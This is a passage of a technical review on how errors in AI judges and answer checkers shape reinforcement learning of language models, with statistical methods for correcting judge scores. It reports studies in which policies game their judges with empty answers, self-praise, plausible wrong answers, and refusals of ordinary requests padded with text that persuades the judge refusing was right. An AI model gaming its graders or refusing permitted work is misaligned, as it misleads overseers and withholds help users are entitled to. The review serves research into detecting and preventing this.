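The policies also turned differences in rejection rate into something close to an all-or-nothing rule. At its strictest, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. The policy trained with it declined to answer 89% and 5% of these questions, respectively. This fits the condition that answering stops being worthwhile when sensitivity falls below one half. But the condition is only a rough guide, since rejecting four of the twelve answers was enough to make Llama lose 85% of the category in the strict test. Yue and Vance also report that a rule based on expected reward failed to explain the differences between judges.

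### The policies still had the answers

When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policies trained with the four strict judges correctly answered 95% of the questions about capitals of former states that they had declined to answer, and the Qwen policies correctly answered 90%. So training had mainly changed whether the policies answered.

The KL penalty probably helped preserve the answers. Without it, 22–94% of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. Some collapsed runs lost knowledge even with the penalty. On NQ-open, another of the three collections, a strict text match served as the answer key and rejected 37–39% of right answers across all kinds of question. Four of six Qwen runs trained with this key ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, they were right on 4% of new questions,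 compared with 26% before training.

Training with a jury of judges did not stop models from declining questions about the capitals of former states. Yue and Vance used the majority vote of five judges and set it to accept 35% of answers. The jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. After training, Llama declined 95% of the former-state capital questions it had known the answers to, and Qwen declined 85%. The judges tended to reject the same answers, as in Kohli's panel. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve training answers, but Yue and Vance did not train with one.

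### What carries over to new questions

Wrongly rewarding answers had a very different effect from wrongly rejecting categories. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policies' wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policies had memorized the rewarded answers to individual training questions.

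The table compares several errors by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions.

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers of at least five words | 0.67 |
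| Rejects right answers to eight types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A judge's error carries over to new questions if it depends on a feature that the policy can recognize in a new question or reproduce in a new answer. The policy can give a long answer to any question, whereas "Edirne" is useless as an answer to most. In all eight runs that rewarded long answers, they spread to new questions.

Correct verdicts about single answers hardly carried over to new questions either. Training with a knowledgeable grader corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training on the policy's own majority answers. Grading against those majority answers worked surprisingly well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training and used the most common one as the key if at least 20 agreed. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over six combinations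 of policy and question set, policies trained this way came within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of the true reward reached by training with the answer key. Llama declined to answer only 11% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Qwen 9%. But the method fell 3.4 points short in one combination, where the policy was often confidently wrong.

The researchers found a second lost category, questions of the form "In what country is X?" Policies trained with the strict judges declined 83% of fresh questions of this kind that Llama had almost always answered correctly before training, compared with 42% under matched random rejections and 3% with the answer key. The excess over random rejections disappeared at the more lenient threshold that matched the key.

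Both categories come from PopQA, and most settings had only two to six runs. Yue and Vance wrote the list of former states themselves after noticing the rejections in the training data. They studied only short answers from small models. In a first attempt at open-ended requests, the judges' wrong rejections did not concentrate on any category, so they did not train a policy and left open whether the effect occurs on such requests.

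### Errors that differ by language

In Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, the verifier is a rule-based checker that requires an exact text match, not an AI judge. Three models wrote eight answers to each of 80 school maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. The checker accepted no wrong answers, so its $J$ for language $l$ is

$$J(l)=1-\text{false-negative rate}(l).$$

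| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The checker rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct Japanese answers. In 307 of 308 cases, the model had put the number in angle brackets. On a fixed set of test answers with the same format variations in each language, the checker's error rates were almost identical across languages. Its error rates differed by language only when it graded models that formatted their answers differently in different languages.

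The format of the response therefore causes these errors, although the language of the question predicts them. The policy can learn to omit the brackets if some responses in a group omit them, but if every response has them, the checker gives the whole group zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Asking for a plain number almost eliminated the differences between languages in the checker's errors, although Qwen3-8B was still less accurate in Japanese.

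In a small test, training with the checker did not remove its bias. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the gap in the checker's error rate between the best and worst languages went from 41.7 to 50.0 points. The test had only 68 responses per model, too few to establish that the gap really grew.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares AI judges and reward models on the same material in 23 languages and reports that they favor languages with less training text. A fixed bonus for a language would cancel if every response to a prompt used that language, but not if the policy could choose its language, as Qwen did when it switched to Chinese to avoid a checker that rejected English.

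### Wrong keys from the model's own mistakes

An error can also reverse the reward on a particular question. Suppose the right answer is 12, but the answer key lists 18, a mistake that the policy often makes. If three of eight responses give 12, three give 18 and two give something else, each 18 gets an advantage of +1.29 and all the others get −0.77, so the update discourages the right answer as strongly as the two other wrong ones. A judge without a key would cause the same reversal on any question where it made the same mistake as the policy.

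In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong keys of this kind. They started with the wrong answers from Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* and found that 16.4% of the examples were unsuitable, mostly because the supposedly wrong answer was right. Removing those examples left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

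Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew. Average accuracy across maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong keys than with correct keys, and 9.8 points lower with 100%. During training, the average reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong keys as with correct ones, because the policy already tended to make the mistakes that the wrong keys rewarded. The policy's word choices also became less varied, which gave it fewer chances to find the right answer.

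This is consistent with the finding that wrongly rewarded trivia answers don't affect answers to other questions, because a faulty method of solving equations, unlike a wrong capital, applies to many new problems. Some of the loss also comes from missing information rather than from learning mistakes. With only wrong keys, the policy scored 1.2 to 5.6 points below one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

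Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five larger models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The study covers only tasks with definite answers, so the size of the loss may differ for open-ended work.

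### Why averages hide the loss

Losing a category of questions barely changes the average if the category is a small part of the test. Yue and Vance's 750 test questions included only 11 on former-state capitals that Llama had known. If Llama declined all 11, the average true reward would fall by 0.7 points out of 100.

Abstention rates don't reveal these errors either. In the test that changed twelve verdicts at the lenient threshold, Llama abstained on 8% of ordinary test questions when it kept the category and on 6% when it lost the category. Across all three question sets, the strictest judges changed which answers the policies withheld without increasing the total. Policies trained with these judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections.

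Single-attempt accuracy can also hide losses. Zhu and Kang's policy trained with only wrong keys did slightly better than the untrained model on one attempt, but its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts per problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Presumably the models became more consistent on problems they already often solved.

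Even a breakdown by category can miss the problem if the categories are too broad. Yue and Vance measured how often the strict judges rejected right answers that Llama was sure of. Of ten types of question, those about capitals had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. Most of the training questions about capitals concerned familiar countries, whose capitals the judges usually accepted.

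## Which judge errors a model learns to exploit

Training can only reward what the policy writes. If a judge accepts a certain kind of worthless answer but the policy never produces one, the flaw does no harm. Whether a flaw affects training therefore depends on the policy and the prompts as well as the judge.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that learned to exploit the more accurate of two judges. Both judges were small models that compared maths answers with a reference answer whenever a rule-based checker had rejected them. One was an off-the-shelf reasoning model, and the other was the same model after extra training in grading. On a fixed test set, the extra training raised the share of right answers accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were right from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement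 learning with the more accurate judge, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. The policy had begun to submit answers with no content, which the judge accepted. The off-the-shelf judge trained a good policy, although it often accepted empty answers too when tested directly.

### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin explain such cases with a quantity they call exposure. It combines how often the starting policy writes a faulty pattern, $\hat p$, with the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern:

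$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

Multiplying this by $N$, the number of responses in each training step, gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step. With 256 responses, a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only 0.4% of the time gets about 0.9 rewards per step, while one that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the policy writes 2% of the time gets about 3.1.

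Known faulty patterns are usually much rarer than that. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds, such as empty answers and unsupported claims to be correct, in 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found only 19 examples. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, or about one reward every 36 steps. In their main runs, the lowest exposure of any pattern that the policy later exploited was 1.92, about 70 times higher.

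To test the idea, the researchers had to make the patterns more common. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with faulty ones. They divided the 14 patterns into three groups. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. Each pattern was therefore rare in one version and common in another, while a given judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

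Lyu and colleagues then trained the policies for 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three controls with no faulty examples. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, none of them controls.

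The table shows how often three measures, all taken before training, picked out the pattern that the policy exploited first.

| Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure | Highest false-positive rate | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with only two added patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the main runs, the first pattern to spread was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often. The six extra runs were a stricter test. Faulty answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers chose the two patterns so that exposure and one of the other measures would rank them differently.

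The false-positive rate works better for the simpler task of telling patterns that get exploited from those that don't. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The judge's overall accuracy did worse than chance.

These results also help explain the puzzle from Huang and colleagues. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies on hard problems with each of Huang's judges, all three exploited the more accurate judge but only one exploited the off-the-shelf judge. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on just over 60% of problems, while the off-the-shelf judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. The policy that exploited the off-the-shelf judge was also the only one whose exposure with that judge exceeded 1.92.

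### Waiting longer and blocking a flaw

The time until exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The researchers' fitted line predicts about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 and about 70 at an exposure of 4. Extending it to 0.03 gives roughly 10,000 steps. That is far outside the data, but it suggests that a flaw that is harmless for 300 steps might not stay so in a much longer run. Fine-tuning data can also raise exposure by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which fine-tuning data with about 1% cheating examples was enough for cheating to return during reinforcement learning.

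Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. Once that pattern makes up most of each group, the group's mean reward is close to the pattern's acceptance rate, so another pattern can earn a positive average advantage only if the judge accepts it more often. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge had a higher false-positive rate for it than for the first. In three of these runs, the second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

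Blocking a known flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, a modified grader rejected the pattern that had spread first in an otherwise identical run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The evidence comes from one small policy, short maths answers and patterns that the researchers added themselves. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. A larger model might find patterns that nobody has listed, and nobody can calculate exposure for those in advance.

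### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern spread, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

The advantage formula accounts for much of this difference. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

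$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

This gives an accepted response an advantage of 2.65 when the judge accepts one response in eight and 0.38 when it accepts seven. The implementation that Lyu and colleagues used makes these numbers about 6% smaller. Early in training, the three judges with exploitable flaws accepted about 19–23% of responses to hard prompts and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but the advantage would still be about twice as large on hard prompts as on easy ones.

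The judge also rejects some responses with the faulty pattern, and those get a negative advantage. If it accepts a share $f$ of them, their average advantage is

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of +1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all responses, but −0.08 when it accepts 64%. So the same flaw can spread on hard prompts and die out on easy ones. This average advantage multiplied by the pattern's frequency is a slightly better predictor than exposure, with a ranking accuracy of 99.3%. However, the hard and easy prompts came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference between them.

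### Features that accompany good work

Wang and colleagues used the artificial bonuses described earlier to study flaws that accompany an answer rather than replace it. Their test environment, CHERRL, gives every feature the same bonus, so differences between features must come from the policy and the task. They tried four features on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

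To explain the timing, they measured how closely each feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The odds ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that a failed one does. If 10% of successful responses and 17% of failed ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or about 0.54.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
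|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instruction following | A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |

Within each task, features with a higher odds ratio spread sooner, likely because ordinary learning makes successful responses more common and so raises the exposure of the features they contain. The order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues made the bonus smaller or larger. The policy never exploited the other two features, blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in medical answers. The researchers suspect this is because it wrote them too rarely.

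Some features also spread slowly after the policy discovers them. The fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked to use that format, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

Self-praise was the last feature to spread in both tasks, but it did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus and 31.7 before training. On medical questions, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. The instruction-following policy trained with the self-praise bonus still did slightly better than the untrained model on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model. Wang and colleagues suspect that this grader rewarded the same features.

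### Looking for exploitation in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs to find when exploitation starts. The agent is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses which shortcut is spreading, measures it and then narrows down the step where it began. The best version found exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of the starting steps were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run with the fixed format. Monitors that examined each step separately missed exploitation in three of the runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

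Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot reliably reveal wrong verdicts. The agent also uses outside knowledge, which lets it recognize self-praise as a shortcut without being told. It should have more trouble recognizing a wrong answer that looks right.

### Wrong answers that look right

A policy rarely gives empty answers, but it often makes plausible mistakes. A judge that must decide whether a solution looks correct without a reference answer therefore has many chances to err from the first training step.

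Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths with eight such judges, in 12 combinations. About half of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's sampled answers were wrong at the start. A 3-billion-parameter judge, with its threshold set to accept 80% of the right answers, also accepted 36% of the wrong ones, so about 11 of the 64 answers in each step were wrongly accepted without any seeding.

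This judge's $J$ was 0.44, so its errors would only have slowed learning if they had been random. Instead, its false-positive rate rose to 78%, while the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 61% to 59%. Training with correct rewards raised accuracy by about 5 points. In one typical answer that fooled a larger judge, every step was right except the last sum.

Wang also asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up less deeply exploited, with a correlation of −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and may be zero. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was exploited 3.5 times sooner. But 12 judge-policy combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. The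 judge was also at least as large as the policy in all but one of them, so the results are little evidence of what happens when a policy becomes much more capable than its judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows that a judge's signed bias, the gap between its acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy, can't be more than the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts. Answering without written reasoning kept its accuracy at about 20%, while its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%. The gap therefore reached about 74 points, close to the limit of about 80. When the model could reason first, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

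The wrong answers also fooled other judges. Even a rule that required judges from three model families to agree accepted 55% of them. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, and when this judge supplied the rewards, the rate stayed at zero throughout training. This judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the policy. However, it will also reject right answers to problems it can't solve, and it needs a task with a definite answer to compare.

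Training without reference answers can work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labels to adjust a judge's probabilities to match its actual success rate. Training with this judge improved Qwen3-1.7B by 4.65 points on MATH-500, and the gap between judge reward and truth stayed stable. However, on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge assigned an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right, and training with an answer key worked better.

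### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Liu and colleagues compared judges by training each one to imitate the same "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies with these judges and had the gold judge grade the results. The table shows how closely some of the trained judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
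|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |

Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed exploitation but never prevented it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. The judge with the lowest agreement in the table was one of only two that trained policies the gold judge rated highly. Gupta and Joshi report a similar mismatch for a judge that uses checklists, which scored below specialized reward models on a standard test of judging but trained better policies.

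The rising gold scores were misleading, though. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text meant to persuade the judge that refusing was right. The gold judge gave these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic. GPT-4.1 also overrated the small Llama model, preferring its creative writing to a standard competitor's 89.6% of the time, a better result than several far more capable models achieved.

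The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so the policy learned tricks that worked on both. The gold judge's scores exposed the other judges' flaws because it did not share them. A second judge can reveal only the errors that it doesn't make itself, so people had to read the responses to discover the shared ones.

Reasoning does not always help, since the most robust judge in the tests by Huang and colleagues gave its verdict without writing any. It accepted at most about 1% of each main kind of deceptive answer, and in training its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers can mislead a judge by steering its written reasoning. However, their judge only had to compare a short answer with a reference, while the judges in the study by Liu and colleagues had to assess open-ended work, where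 reasoning may be necessary to notice problems.

A larger judge isn't reliably safer either. Huang and colleagues fooled a general model with 72 billion parameters 1.2% of the time on average, but they fooled a maths version of the same size 12.0% of the time.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

A judge that grades with a rubric can err on each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models provided reference verdicts. On medical rubrics, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, compared with 4.8% and 3.2% for the strong judge.

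Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects, with no upward trend. The pattern for the weak judge was the same with larger policies, up to 32 billion parameters.

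The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims the response only implied, or accepted something related to what the criterion required. Responses that trigger these errors are much closer to normal writing than an empty answer is, so a policy can easily find them by chance.

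Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They had the policy write answers given the rubric, then measured how much less likely those answers were without it. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

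A strong judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. When the panel graded answers to medical questions with the rubrics, on 85.8% of prompts it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge. When it judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or avoiding faults. Answers also got longer during training, which suggests that a length bias can come from the rubric even if the judge has none.

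### Changing the target during training

If a policy exploits particular criteria because they are rewarded at every step, randomly leaving some out should make that harder. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed roughly 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. It scored all the responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

Dropping a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies a response's lead over its group by $1-f$ on average, and dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes this. But dropping criteria also adds noise, and it adds more when the lead depends on one criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of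 the lead is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second.

Yang and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results on different benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout of grading criteria, Qwen3-8B's science score from Sonnet peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, while its scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. With 50% dropout, the Sonnet score peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropout raised the score by 7 points on science and 2 points on medicine. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria and giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses were each slightly worse than dropping none.

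Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the policy can usually still earn reward for tidiness. Dropping them as one block removes all three 50% of the time.

The benefit lasted through two full passes over the training data, but each setting had only one run. Dropout also does not correct the judge's errors. A shortcut that fools the judge still earns a positive reward on average whenever its criterion remains, which may be why scores still fell after their peak, though more slowly.

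## Correcting rewards with measured error rates

Epidemiologists can use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is if they know how often the test is wrong. Developers can correct a judge's average score in the same way. Correcting the rewards for individual responses is harder, and using the same error rates for every response can make a structured error worse.

### Working back from verdicts

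If a judge has a false-positive rate of $f$ and a share $p$ of the responses are good, it accepts a share $a=f+Jp$ of them, as before. Solving for $p$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p=\frac{a-f}{J}.$$

In the hypothetical drug trial described earlier, the formula converts the measured response rates of 76% and 48% back to the true rates of (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 80% and (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7 = 40%.

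The matrix method, which Barron presented in 1977, makes the same correction with counts. Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013), in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, explain it for studies that misclassify people's exposure, but the algebra is the same for a judge's verdicts. If $s$ is the judge's sensitivity,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{accepted}\\ \text{rejected}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}s & f\\ 1-s & 1-f\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{good}\\ \text{bad}\end{pmatrix}.$$

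Inverting the matrix turns the numbers of accepted and rejected responses into estimates of how many are good and bad. The inversion divides by $J$, so it fails when $J$ is zero. A judge with five grades needs a five-by-five matrix, which has 20 separate probabilities to estimate.

Barron's version assumes nondifferential error, so every group has the same matrix. Greenland and Kleinbaum extended it to differential error by giving each group its own. Suppose the length-biased judge from the earlier example accepts 500 of 1,000 short answers and 625 of 1,000 long ones. Its false-positive rate is 0.10 and its $J$ is 0.8 for short answers, while for long answers the values are 0.40 and 0.5. The corrected counts of right answers are (500 − 100)/0.8 = 500 short and (625 − 400)/0.5 = 450 long, which match the true counts.

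### Correcting with predictive values

The matrix method starts from the share of good responses that the judge accepts. In 1990 Marshall proposed starting from the verdicts instead. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted responses that are good, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of rejected responses that are bad. The share of good responses is then

$$p=\text{PPV}\times a+(1-\text{NPV})\times(1-a).$$

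For the long answers, the PPV is 0.648 and the NPV is 0.88, which gives 0.648 × 0.625 + 0.12 × 0.375 = 0.45. This "inverse" method never divides by $J$, so its estimates always lie between 0 and 1. Nouri and colleagues found it more efficient than the matrix method in every situation they simulated.

Its weakness is that predictive values depend on how common good responses are. The uniform judge accepts 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. If 47.5% of a policy's answers are right, 77% of the accepted answers are right. That share rises to 94% if 80% of the policy's answers are right, although the judge hasn't changed. Two groups can therefore have different predictive values even when the judge's errors are nondifferential.

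Nouri and colleagues applied both methods to a study of sudden infant death and mothers' use of antibiotics during pregnancy. The study relied on interviews, and medical records supplied the trusted answers for a validation sample. Without correction, the odds ratio was 1.12. When the researchers let the error rates differ between mothers of infants who died and other mothers, the matrix method gave 1.31 and the inverse method 1.28. The matrix correction more than doubled the variance of the log odds ratio, and the inverse correction raised it by 70%. Neither corrected result rules out no association. A third method, maximum likelihood, gave 1.66 when the error rates were assumed equal in the two groups and 1.01 when they were allowed to differ, so the conclusion can depend heavily on that assumption.

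### Choosing the validation sample

Each method needs different trusted labels.

| Method | What to measure | Responses to label |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix, nondifferential | One sensitivity and one false-positive rate | Good and bad responses in any proportion |
| Matrix, differential | Both rates in each group | Good and bad responses from each group |
| Inverse | Both predictive values in each group | Accepted and rejected responses from each group, with the same share of good ones as in the main data |

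Developers know a judge's verdicts before they collect trusted labels, so the easiest plan is to label some accepted and some rejected responses. This gives the predictive values directly, but estimating the error rates requires weighting each sample by the size of its group. Suppose a trusted grader checks 100 of the 625 accepted long answers and 100 of the 375 rejected ones, and finds that 35 and 88 are wrong. Scaling these counts to the full groups gives about 219 wrong answers among those accepted and 330 among those rejected, for a false-positive rate of 219/549, or 0.40. Using the raw counts would give 35/123, or only 0.28.

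Samples that deliberately include hard cases cause a similar problem. In Crayton's study of invented cities, films and scientists, the scorer's positive predictive value for the neutral prompt was 0.67 in a sample enriched with hard cases and 0.96 in a representative one. The enriched sample is useful for finding new kinds of error, but the error rates used in a correction should come from the representative sample.

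### Correcting average scores

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to AI judges. They point out that the same judge can overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. For example, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above.

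They also provide a confidence interval, based on the variance

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{N}+\frac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses the judge scores, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the validation sample. Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then add labels where they reduce the variance most. For the long answers in the example, the formula favours labelling two wrong answers for every right one.

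The formula is inefficient when the validation sample is representative, because it uses the trusted labels only to estimate error rates, although they could also be used to estimate the share of good responses directly. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels more fully by taking the judge's acceptance rate and subtracting the judge's average error in the validation sample. For long answers, that is 62.5% minus 17.5 points, or 45%. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge gets.

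*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any estimate can be without further assumptions. The reasoning resembles Marshall's, since it replaces each verdict with the share of answers given that verdict that are actually good.

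The differences can be large. For the length-biased judge, these variance formulas give the number of trusted labels needed to estimate the true gap between long and short answers to within 5 points with 95% confidence, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Method | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | about 2,550 |
| Trusted labels alone, no judge | about 1,530 |
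| PPI | about 1,030 |
| PPI++ with the best weights | about 840 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge. But it still works when the share of good responses changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose developers measure the uniform judge's average error as +8.4 points when the policy gets 47.5% of its answers right. When the policy later gets 80% right, the judge accepts 77%. Subtracting the old error from 77% gives 68.6%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.77 − 0.25)/0.65 = 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

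No statistical method can get much out of a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the value of the trusted labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades. For the length-biased judge, this factor is 2.8 on short answers but only 1.4 on long ones. If the judge agrees with the trusted grader no more often than the evaluated model is right, the factor can't exceed 2, so the judge saves at most half the labels. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. A policy that overtakes its judge during training would reach this limit, unless judging the task is much easier than doing it.

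Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can agree with the trusted grader 85% of the time and still overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. That agreement rate alone therefore can't establish which of two models is better unless their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

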